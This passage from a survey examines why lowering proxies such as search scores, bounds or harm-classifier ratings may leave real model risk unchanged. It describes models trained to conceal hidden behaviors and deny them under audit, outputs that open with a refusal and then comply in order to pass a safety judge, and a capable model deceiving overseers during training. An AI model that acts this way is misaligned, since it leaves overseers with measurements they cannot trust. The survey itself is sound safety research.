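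Because IBP's bound is loose, training against it can restrict a network more than safety requires. If any output above 1.5 counts as a failure, the network is already safe, but IBP cannot certify it. Training would have to shrink the output weights by a quarter, which lowers the bound to 1.5 and the true maximum to 0.75. Restrictions like this make a network less able to fit its data. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that certified training gains robustness by sacrificing ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Wong and colleagues observed that certified guarantees did not match the robustness that adversarial training achieved in tests.

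Training with a tighter upper bound often gives worse results, even though a tighter bound should restrict the network less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that IBP often beats methods with tighter bounds, even when they are compared by how many examples can be certified for the trained network. The 2024 paper describes the same pattern for ordinary accuracy. It cites the explanation that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change and create many poor local minima, so gradient descent has trouble lowering them.

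According to the 2024 paper, leading methods go further and train with IBP bounds that are deliberately smaller than a valid bound would be, because this restricts the network less and improves performance. Training on an invalid bound doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as a separate, valid method certifies the finished network. A developer who trains a language model against a search has no such certificate. Even for the small digit classifiers, exact verification took too much computation when Wong and colleagues tripled the permitted change.

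### A lower bound on how readily a model misbehaves

For language models, developers depend mostly on search, and rare behaviors are hard to search for. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a search that samples only a few answers will almost always give it a score of zero, the same score as a prompt that never produces one. The scores then provide no basis for choosing which prompts to improve.

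The nonprofit research lab Transluce proposed a way around this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, describes the propensity bound (PRBO) as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses match a plain-language description. Transluce trained other language models to write realistic prompts and used the PRBO to guide them.

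The bound needs three ingredients. The target model gives response y to prompt x with probability p(y|x). A judge gives the response a score S(x, y), which is higher the better it fits the description. A separate proposal model q(y|x) shows the behavior more readily than the target does. In its simplest form, the quantity of interest is

propensity(x) = log E_p[ exp S(x, y) ]

Suppose the score S is 0 for a response that fully shows the behavior and a large negative number for one that doesn't. Then exp S is 1 or almost 0, and its average is close to the probability of the behavior. Responses that partly show the behavior get values in between, so the average reflects both how often the behavior appears and how strong it is.

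Sampling from the target would rarely produce the behavior, so the next step is to sample from the proposal and correct for the difference:

E_p[ exp S ] = E_q[ ( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) × exp S ]

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

propensity(x) ≥ E_q[ S(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) ]

The right side is the PRBO. It modifies the ELBO over wordings, from the discussion of unlearning, by adding a judge's score and replacing the fixed dataset with a proposal model. The gap between the two sides is again a KL divergence, and it is zero when the proposal's distribution over responses matches the target's, reweighted by exp S.

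The correction makes the search possible. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that the reward can improve as high-scoring responses from the proposal become more likely under the target, even before the target has produced any. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, also describes the PRBO as providing a smoother reward.

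Searching for prompts that raise the PRBO is sound. If the search raises it from −14 to −3, the average of exp S at the prompt it finds must be at least 0.05, however poor the proposal is. Anyone can confirm the result by sampling from the target. According to *Oversight Assistants*, a post by a co-founder of Transluce, the method can scale because checking that a response shows an unwanted behavior is much easier than finding the behavior.

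The guarantee depends on how the judge labels the behavior. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models. They found that searches often exploit gaps in the judge's instructions, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit. For example, their initial judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. They had people review the transcripts and revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'.

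### What a low PRBO leaves open

A low PRBO doesn't show that the behavior is rare, because there is a gap at each of two searches:

propensity at the worst prompt = PRBO at the prompt found + gap from the proposal + gap from the prompt search

Suppose that the worst prompt produces the behavior 10% of the time, while the best prompt the search has found produces it 2% of the time. The proposal favors wordings that the target seldom uses, so the PRBO at that prompt corresponds to only 0.1%. In logarithms,

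−2.30 = −6.91 + 3.00 + 1.61

Training the target to lower this PRBO could make the behavior rarer everywhere. It could instead make the target avoid only the wordings that the proposal samples most often, which widens the first gap, or behave well only on the prompt that the search found, which widens the second. In either of the last two cases, the worst prompt could still produce the behavior 10% of the time.

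Training a target model to lower its PRBO is a natural next step, but no published work appears to have done it. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* keeps the target and the proposal fixed and trains only the model that writes the prompts. In the discussion under *Oversight Assistants*, one reader suggests that training directly against such searches may be acceptable, but asks for clearer thinking about how much of it is safe, which the thread doesn't settle. The author mostly agrees. The same reader later adds that a more capable target could learn to deceive the overseer during training, but that oversight tools add less value if developers can use them only for audits.

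Developers already automate the cycle of finding failures and training them away. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced A3, an agent that fine-tunes language models to correct safety failures with minimal human intervention. The cycle resembles adversarial training with a strong attack if the search runs again with fresh prompts after each round. But if the final test reuses the training prompts, a good result is only weak evidence of how the model will behave on other prompts.

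In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that pass a weak search. They gave 56 language models hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user, and trained them not to confess when asked. An audit that relied on direct questions would find nothing, although the behaviors are present.

### Comparing models by what a search finds

Search results also influence which model people consider safer. Bloom, an auditing tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios for a chosen behavior and reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which the behavior scores at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic compared 16 models this way and treated a lower rate as a sign that a model was less prone to the behavior. That is reasonable for the scenarios Bloom generates, but a model could also have a low rate because its failures are harder for Bloom to elicit.

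*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) extends Bloom by letting the auditor revise its approach between rounds and by steering the target's responses toward the behavior. It elicited more than Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, including rare behaviors that Bloom largely missed. Bloom eventually reached the same level, but only with many more samples. According to the team's post about the work, the stronger search overturned the earlier safety rankings. Dieng and colleagues' warning against choosing between models by the ELBO applies to these rankings too.

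A high elicitation rate doesn't show that a behavior is common in ordinary use, either. Schwettmann points out that the searches find situations where a behavior occurs but don't measure how likely those situations are in the real world. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports similar criticism of tests in which researchers look for concerning behavior, because it is unclear how prevalent the behavior is. So a search result gives a lower bound on the worst case but not on the average case.

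### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another approach is to estimate how likely a failure is across a range of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem simple enough that the true answers were known. They tested small language models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code tokens. For each kind, they estimated how often the model's most probable next token would be a particular target token.

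The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton determined the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token at all.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that favors the rare output and corrects for the difference:

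P(output) = E_q[ ( p(x) / q(x) ) × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0) ]

This is the correction from the PRBO without the logarithm, so the estimate is right on average instead of being a lower bound. In a single run, though, it behaves much like a lower bound. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average can exceed ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, but there is no similar limit on how often it can be far too low.

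Suppose two families of inputs trigger the output, each with a probability of one in a million. The search draws from family A half the time and from family B once in a billion draws. In 65,536 draws, it will almost certainly miss family B and estimate the total probability at one in a million, half the true value. About once in 15,000 runs, it will hit family B and overestimate the probability by a factor of several thousand, which makes the average across runs correct. If training removes family A, the estimate usually drops to zero, even though half of the original probability remains.

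Wu and Hilton note that a developer could make a rare output less likely by training the model to lower the output's estimated probability. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this means finding inputs that trigger the output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training.

They were therefore also interested in estimates that don't require finding an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. No search could feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. For language models, they tried splitting the internal vector just before the output into two parts and treating the parts as independent. Each first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion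 artificial ones.

This method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Its weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be large, and each is large for 1% of inputs. The probability of failure is 0.01% if the parts are independent, but 1% if they are always large together. Training to lower a QLD estimate could make the parts depend on each other in a way that the estimate ignores, so it doesn't provide a sound bound either.

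The ranking of the methods also depends on how one counts errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with

p/p̂ − log( p/p̂ ) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment. When they ran the same benchmark without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero because the search found no triggering input. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

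The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-100-million event could be eight successive one-in-ten events. It moves through the model's internal vectors instead of searching over text. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's, but they varied more from token to token. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD did better because of its upward bias. For safety, an estimate that errs on the high side may be preferable, though a method that tends to overestimate can still produce estimates that are too low.

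All these tests involve one token at a time, on very small models. More recent work estimates the probability of whole responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) builds the proposal by altering the target's own weights or internal activity until the behavior becomes common. A good proposal must produce the behavior more often while keeping roughly the same mix of responses the target gives when it misbehaves. Such a proposal would also make the PRBO nearly tight.

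Plain sampling gives a sound upper bound, as in the leak tests by Scholten and colleagues, but it requires many samples when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion samples with no failures. The result would also hold only for the kinds of input tested.

### Forecasting the worst query at deployment

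In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict model behavior at a much larger scale. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response shows the behavior. This probability can be measurable even if the behavior never appears in a handful of samples. They then extend the pattern among the riskiest queries to queries rarer than any in the test.

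Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions

−log p_n ≈ C / n^k

for large n, where C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that p_n is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Multiplying n by ten has reduced the logarithm by a third. If the pattern continues, p_n will be about 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries in which no response showed the behavior could therefore predict that a much larger deployment will include queries that produce it fairly often.

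Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 generated queries for each substance and four versions of Claude. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

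The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues note that underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is efficient to compute but can be much lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind.

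The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt to the model's responses. The worst of 90,000 random queries is only a lower bound on the worst query someone could write, and an attacker who keeps refining a prompt may find a worse one.

Training on the ten riskiest queries would also undermine the forecast. Their elicitation probabilities would fall, so a forecast with C and k refitted on the same test set could predict a much safer deployment even if the model had barely changed on other queries. A fair forecast would need a new sample of queries not used in training.

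## Lowering the score of a harm classifier

Searches and forecasts both need a way to decide whether an output is harmful. People can't read millions of outputs, so developers usually rely on a classifier, a second model that scores how likely each output is to be harmful. They also use these scores to choose training data and to reward or penalize a model during training. If these scores fall, the model may be doing less harm, or its harmful outputs may have changed in ways the classifier misses.

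In any batch of outputs,

true harm = flagged outputs − false alarms + missed harm

A false alarm is a harmless output that the classifier flags, and missed harm is the number of harmful outputs it doesn't flag. If there are no false alarms, the flagged count is a lower bound on the number of harmful outputs, and the missed harm is the difference between the two. If there are false alarms, the flagged count can be higher or lower than the true number, so it isn't a bound in either direction.

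For example, a model might write 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. A classifier flags 80 of the harmful ones and nothing else. Training then cuts the number of flags to 5.

| | Before | After, if the misses stay the same | After, if harmful outputs only change form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed | 20 | 20 | 95 |
| True harm | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Share of harm flagged | 80% | 20% | 5% |

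The flagged count falls by 94% in both cases, but harm falls by three quarters in one and not at all in the other. The classifier also catches a smaller share of the harm in both cases, so a drop in that share doesn't prove that the harm has only changed form.

If the classifier flags some harmless text, the count of flagged responses can also fall because the model writes less of that text. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human reviewers checked 76 responses that an automated judge had labeled unsafe and relabeled 11.33% of them as safe.

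### Toxicity scores in 2021

An early study of this problem used Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, meaning language rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to lower the scores of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways:

- Data filtering removed web pages with high scores before training. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages.
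- Output filtering drew up to four continuations of a prompt and used a different classifier to pick one with a low score.
- Steering adjusted the model's internal activity as it wrote, using a small classifier trained on that activity.

The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. The table shows how often at least one scored above 0.5 and how well the scores correlated with human ratings.

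| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Strictest data filtering | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filtering | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Data and output filtering | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method. Average human ratings of toxicity largely fell along with the average Perspective score, so any growth in missed harm was too small to cancel the improvement. But none of the methods adjusted the model's weights directly to lower that score, so this was a mild test.

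Among continuations scoring above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the methods became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false alarms, although only three were left to rate when all three methods were combined. With the strictest data filtering, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the ordinary model.

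As toxic texts became rarer, most of the classifier's flags would eventually be false alarms, even if its error rates stayed the same. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and flags 1% of harmless ones. When 10% of texts are toxic, false alarms make up 10% of the flags. When only 0.5% are toxic, they make up 71%. Training that lowers the score further then mostly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether further reductions in the score would make the model less toxic to human readers.

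Much of the loss in prediction quality was on text by and about minority groups. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% in White-aligned English. Data filtering made the model worse at predicting both, and the loss was larger for African-American English. It also hurt predictions of text about women more than text about men. Among ethnic groups, the largest loss was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

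After the strictest filtering, prompts in African-American English still led to high-scoring continuations more often than prompts in White-aligned English (22% against 14%). Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error.

Welbl and colleagues also show that prediction loss can fail to reveal such damage. If an output filter makes a 100-token text 100 times less likely, the loss on that text rises by at most log(100)/100, or 0.046 per token, so a topic could almost disappear from the model's writing with little change in loss.

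### Cases where scores and human judgment improved together

OpenAI's training for GPT-5 used an automatic safety score as part of the reward, and people also judged the result to be safer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Three to five people then compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing the company's safety policy.

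In a controlled experiment, people rated 90% of answers safe after the new training, compared with 87% after older training that taught the model when to refuse. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% for its predecessor, o3. GPT-5 also scored higher with automatic graders, by 9 percentage points on prompts that could have harmful or legitimate uses and by 10 on malicious ones. The share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

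This is good evidence that a safety score can be a useful training target. But both comparisons start from models that already had safety training, so they don't show how closely the score and human judgment agree when harm falls by a large amount. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in many ways besides the reward.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, report a much larger fall. They edited models' weights to make them answer harmful requests safely. In English, the number of unsafe responses fell from 84 to 7 according to an automatic classifier and from 88 to 3 according to people. In Chinese, it fell from 86 to 5 and from 90 to 3 by the same measures. The edits trained on safe answers instead of lowering the classifier's score. This is the sounder direction, and it also makes the model less likely to exploit the classifier's errors.

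A model that gives few unsafe responses may still be broken. After strong edits, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." The classifier correctly labeled this safe, since it helps nobody do harm. Dong and colleagues therefore began counting both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Stronger edits usually reduced unsafe responses but increased repetitive ones. Similarly, gradient ascent removed T-shirts from an image generator by ruining its other images.

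### A safety judge as the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training moves harm into a classifier's blind spot. The paper uses Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful, and rewards models with 1 − p on harmful prompts. It counts a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful but never confidently flagged a harmless one, so on these data the number of confident flags was a lower bound on the number of harmful responses.

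Two outside judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses during training without affecting the reward. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama-3.1-8B. "Passed harm" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that the outside judge labeled harmful and the training judge confidently passed. Each row is a separate run.

| Training judge and reward | Total harm (Qwen3Guard) | Passed harm (Qwen3Guard) | Passed harm (gpt-oss) |
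|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev, probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev, yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev, yes or no | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard, probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, probability | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

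With Jev's probability as the reward, passed harm fell in all 11 runs, including these two and some on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, although in four of the 11 the fall could have been chance. In most runs, passed harm fell more slowly than the rest of the harm, so it made up a growing share of what remained. This is like the middle case in the example of 1,000 outputs, where the classifier catches a smaller share of the harm even though the total has fallen.

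Passed harm rose when the reward was 1 for any response with p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This reward is the same for a response with p = 0.49 as for one with p = 0.01. It also gives a weaker signal, because all eight responses to a prompt got the same reward 92% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability reward. Either feature might explain the rise, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Total harm still fell by more than a third in one run, so the rise in passed harm offset only part of the improvement. On a standard benchmark of harmful requests, attacks also succeeded less often, about 16% to 17% of the time instead of 29%.

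In the runs with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, the measured harm depended heavily on the outside judge. Almost no harm was left according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss, the number of harmful responses that passed WildGuard more than doubled in one run. Most of the additional responses that gpt-oss labeled harmful began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, as one would expect if harmful outputs had only changed form. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody checked these responses by hand, and the rise was statistically clear in only one of the two runs.

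Human reviewers checked 200 responses from late in two runs with Jev's probability reward. Of 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, the reviewers' final label was "harmful" for only 13.3%. The outside judges therefore overstated the amount of harm that Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine. The review didn't include responses from early in training, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers would have found more or less of this harm as training went on.

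### Outside judges and new human labels

A judge kept out of training can detect harm that the training judge misses. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a judge for evaluation, and also to check for answers that seem safe but are useless, such as unnecessary refusals.

Outside judges are less independent than they seem, though. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, shared 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, when only about three would be expected if their errors were independent. People labeled ten of the confidently passed responses in the review as harmful, and two much stronger models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5, each caught only one of the ten. A stricter confidence threshold helps more. Raising it from 0.93 to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses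 then needed a second judge.

People can turn the flagged count into an upper bound on harm by labeling a new random sample of the outputs that the classifier passed, which limits how much harm it could have missed. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a random 300 of the 995 unflagged ones would contain about 6 harmful outputs if the misses had stayed the same, and about 29 if the harm had only changed form. If a sample of 300 from a large deployment contained none, missed harm would be at most 1% of unflagged outputs with 95% confidence. Scholten and colleagues used this bound for leaks, and it applies to every form of harm that the reviewers recognize.

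Reviewers often disagree about what is harmful. The two annotators who reviewed Jev's responses had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even mental health experts disagreed about the safety of responses, most of all on suicide and self-harm. Their agreement on one factor, how well a response respected boundaries, was only 0.087 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

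### Recalibrating on the trained model's outputs

Human labels can also correct a classifier's flag rate without anyone reading every output. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags and a the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Then

true harm rate = (flag rate − a) / (s − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this long-established correction to language models that grade other models. The paper estimates both error rates from human-labeled outputs and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

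The labels have to come from the trained model's outputs, because training can change s. In the opening example, a is zero and s is 0.8 before training. Dividing the new flag rate of 0.5% by the old s gives a harm rate of about 0.6%, or 6 harmful outputs in 1,000. The real number is 25 in the case where s falls to 0.2, and 100 in the case where it falls to 0.05. The formula gives the right answer in both cases when it uses the new s.

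Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this correction stays unbiased under some differences between labeled and test data that would bias other methods. If harm becomes rarer but the classifier's two error rates stay the same, the correction still works. But training against the classifier can change those error rates, just as training against an unlearning metric can make that metric less reliable.

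The same problem affects a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit into a flag rate:

highest acceptable flag rate = a + (s − a) × limit

With a limit of 1%, a = 0.01 and s = 0.8, the highest acceptable flag rate is 1.79%. If training has lowered s to 0.2, that threshold should be 1.19%. A model with a flag rate of 1.5% would pass under the old calibration but fail under the new one.

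Recalibration becomes difficult when it is most needed. Estimating s requires harmful outputs, and if only 2% of outputs are harmful, people must read about 1,000 to find 20. As s approaches a, the formula also divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the flag rate become large errors in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of scarce labels by restricting the error rates to a plausible range, which introduces a small bias. However, training may move the error rates outside that range.

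Errors in the human labels also carry over. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that people and the automated judge make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle harms, the corrected figure will still be too low.

### An upper bound on the probability of harm

Another approach is to build a score meant to be at least as high as the true risk, as certified training does for a classifier's worst-case loss. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a collection of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a posterior, which is its probability given the data so far, and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail would block any action for which a sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability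 of harm.

The simplest version picks the theory for which posterior × predicted harm is highest. Call this the cautious theory. By definition,

posterior of true theory × its predicted harm ≤ posterior of cautious theory × its predicted harm

With enough independent data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher, so the probability of harm it predicts must be at least as high as the true probability. The proof guarantees that there will eventually be enough data, but gives no way to tell when there is.

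Actions taken by an AI system affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior, the probability it had before any data. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

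true probability of harm ≤ highest harm predicted by any theory kept

and this holds for every action at every step.

For example, three theories might have posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 4.2%. Setting α = 0.01 keeps all three theories, so the bound is 60%. Setting α = 0.1 excludes the third theory, so the bound is 2%, which is far too low if that theory is true.

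Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. All 1,024 possible theories were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and usually underestimated the danger of those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, which has no such guarantee.

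The guarantee requires the true theory to be in the collection and have a prior above zero, and choosing a valid α requires some idea of how high that prior is. The collection must also be countable, meaning that its theories could be numbered in a list. The posteriors must be exact, whereas a real system would have to approximate them with a neural network. The bound is a maximum over theories, so a search that misses the most alarming plausible theory gives a number that is too low. An imperfect search for attacks has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues list approximating the posteriors and searching the theories as open problems, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

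The records of harm must also be accurate. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when it is recorded. The two fit the data equally well as long as every harm is recorded correctly. If the records come from a classifier that misses some harm, each miss is evidence for the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the true theory is likely to stay in the set until the first such error, but the guarantee doesn't hold after that.

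Even a guardrail based on a valid upper bound may block too much. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible output whether it breaks the rules. Under such a policy, a guardrail that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often the guardrail would block something that a user wants.

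In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the harm predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The system withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose coordinated underestimates allow serious harm. However, the proof measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, not by what actually happens. If the data contain too little information about a danger, even an honest predictor could miss it.

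## What the cases share and how often alignment methods lower a lower bound

In all seven cases, the quantity that matters is a total or maximum over many possibilities. Training acts on only some of them, so the rest can stay the same or grow.

| Case | True quantity | What training lowers | What can fill the gap | Evidence of failure | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator forgetting a class | Probability of drawing the class | ELBO of its images | An encoder that no longer matches the posterior | A VAE still drew 0s; gap not measured | Raise the ELBO of substitute images |
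| Penalties in diffusion models | Probability of the bad output | Its ELBO | Filling orders that disagree | Gap measured in a six-parameter model | Lower an upper bound, re-tighten, or match a target |
| Facts in masked diffusion models | Probability of stating the fact | ELBO of one answer | Filling orders and other wordings | Leaks seen; cause not separated | Match predictions made without the question |
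| Facts in ordinary language models | Probability of stating the fact | Probability of one wording | Paraphrases and other languages | Measured | Train on refusals or on current leaks |
| Protected attribute | Information in the vector | What one decoder finds | Information that decoder misses | Measured with new decoders | Erase everything linear decoders can find |
| Failures found by a search | Worst possible loss | Loss at the input found | Inputs the search misses | Measured with stronger attacks | Search harder, or certify |
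| Harm classifier | Number of harmful outputs | Number flagged | Harm the classifier misses | Missed harm rose in some runs and fell in others | Label new random samples |

The clearest measurements of a problem that survived training come from cases without an ELBO. One-step adversarial training produced classifiers with 0% accuracy under a stronger attack, and new decoders recovered gender almost as well after adversarial removal as before it. These failures are easy to measure by running a second attack or training a second decoder. But calculating the exact likelihood of a long answer from a diffusion model takes far too much computation, so most experiments with ELBO penalties report accuracy or sample quality instead.

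### What each repair costs

Lowering an upper bound gives a guarantee however loose the bound is, but a loose bound can make training harder. Wang and colleagues compute the ELBO and the EUBO from the same randomly masked copies of an answer, so the EUBO needs no extra runs of the model. On Sudoku, however, training was slower and less steady with the EUBO than with the ELBO. Setting β to 0 corresponds to the ELBO, and setting it to 1 or more corresponds to the EUBO. Values in between made training unstable on Sudoku and did worse on most tasks than averaging the two bounds. In certified training, a loose bound lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

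Tightening the bound before each downward step takes extra computation. Image classifiers took more than five times as long to train with a seven-step attack as with a one-step attack. Diffusion language models can avoid the ELBO by using the probability of the sampler's path to an answer, but training then has to go back through every denoising step. When Wang and colleagues tried this on MATH500 with eight A100 GPUs, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG. Two other methods of this kind, TraceRL and d2, save time by merging denoising steps, but Tang and colleagues note that this makes the likelihood less accurate.

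Raising the likelihood of a substitute gives training an endpoint, but someone has to choose the substitute, and users then see it. The substitute may be noise, an empty answer or a refusal. AltPO, an unlearning method in the framework by Dorna and colleagues, uses plausible false facts that the model itself wrote, so a user may get a false answer that sounds confident.

How much the model forgets also depends on the target. UNDIAL, another method in the framework, lowers the memorized token's score by a constant and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. If the token starts at 0.99, a constant of 3 gives a target of 0.83, so the model would barely forget it, while 10 gives 0.004. Training may not reach the target either. MDU trains the model to make the same predictions with and without the question, but Lee and colleagues found that the average KL divergence between the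 two fell only from 2.67 to 2.12 at the tokens that carry the stored fact.

A limited guarantee, such as LEACE's or the sampling bound of Scholten and colleagues, can be easy to obtain, but developers who rely on one still need other evidence about nonlinear decoders or reworded questions.

In every case, researchers can test with something that training didn't use, and doing so can reverse a result. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They gave each method 27 tuning trials and chose the settings by how much the model had forgotten and how well it still worked. Gradient difference came first on those two criteria, with a combined score of 0.87. They then added a privacy test that they hadn't used for tuning. It uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. Models score high if they behave like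 one retrained without the forget set. Gradient difference scored 0.003 on this test, and its overall score dropped to 0.009, the lowest of the eight.

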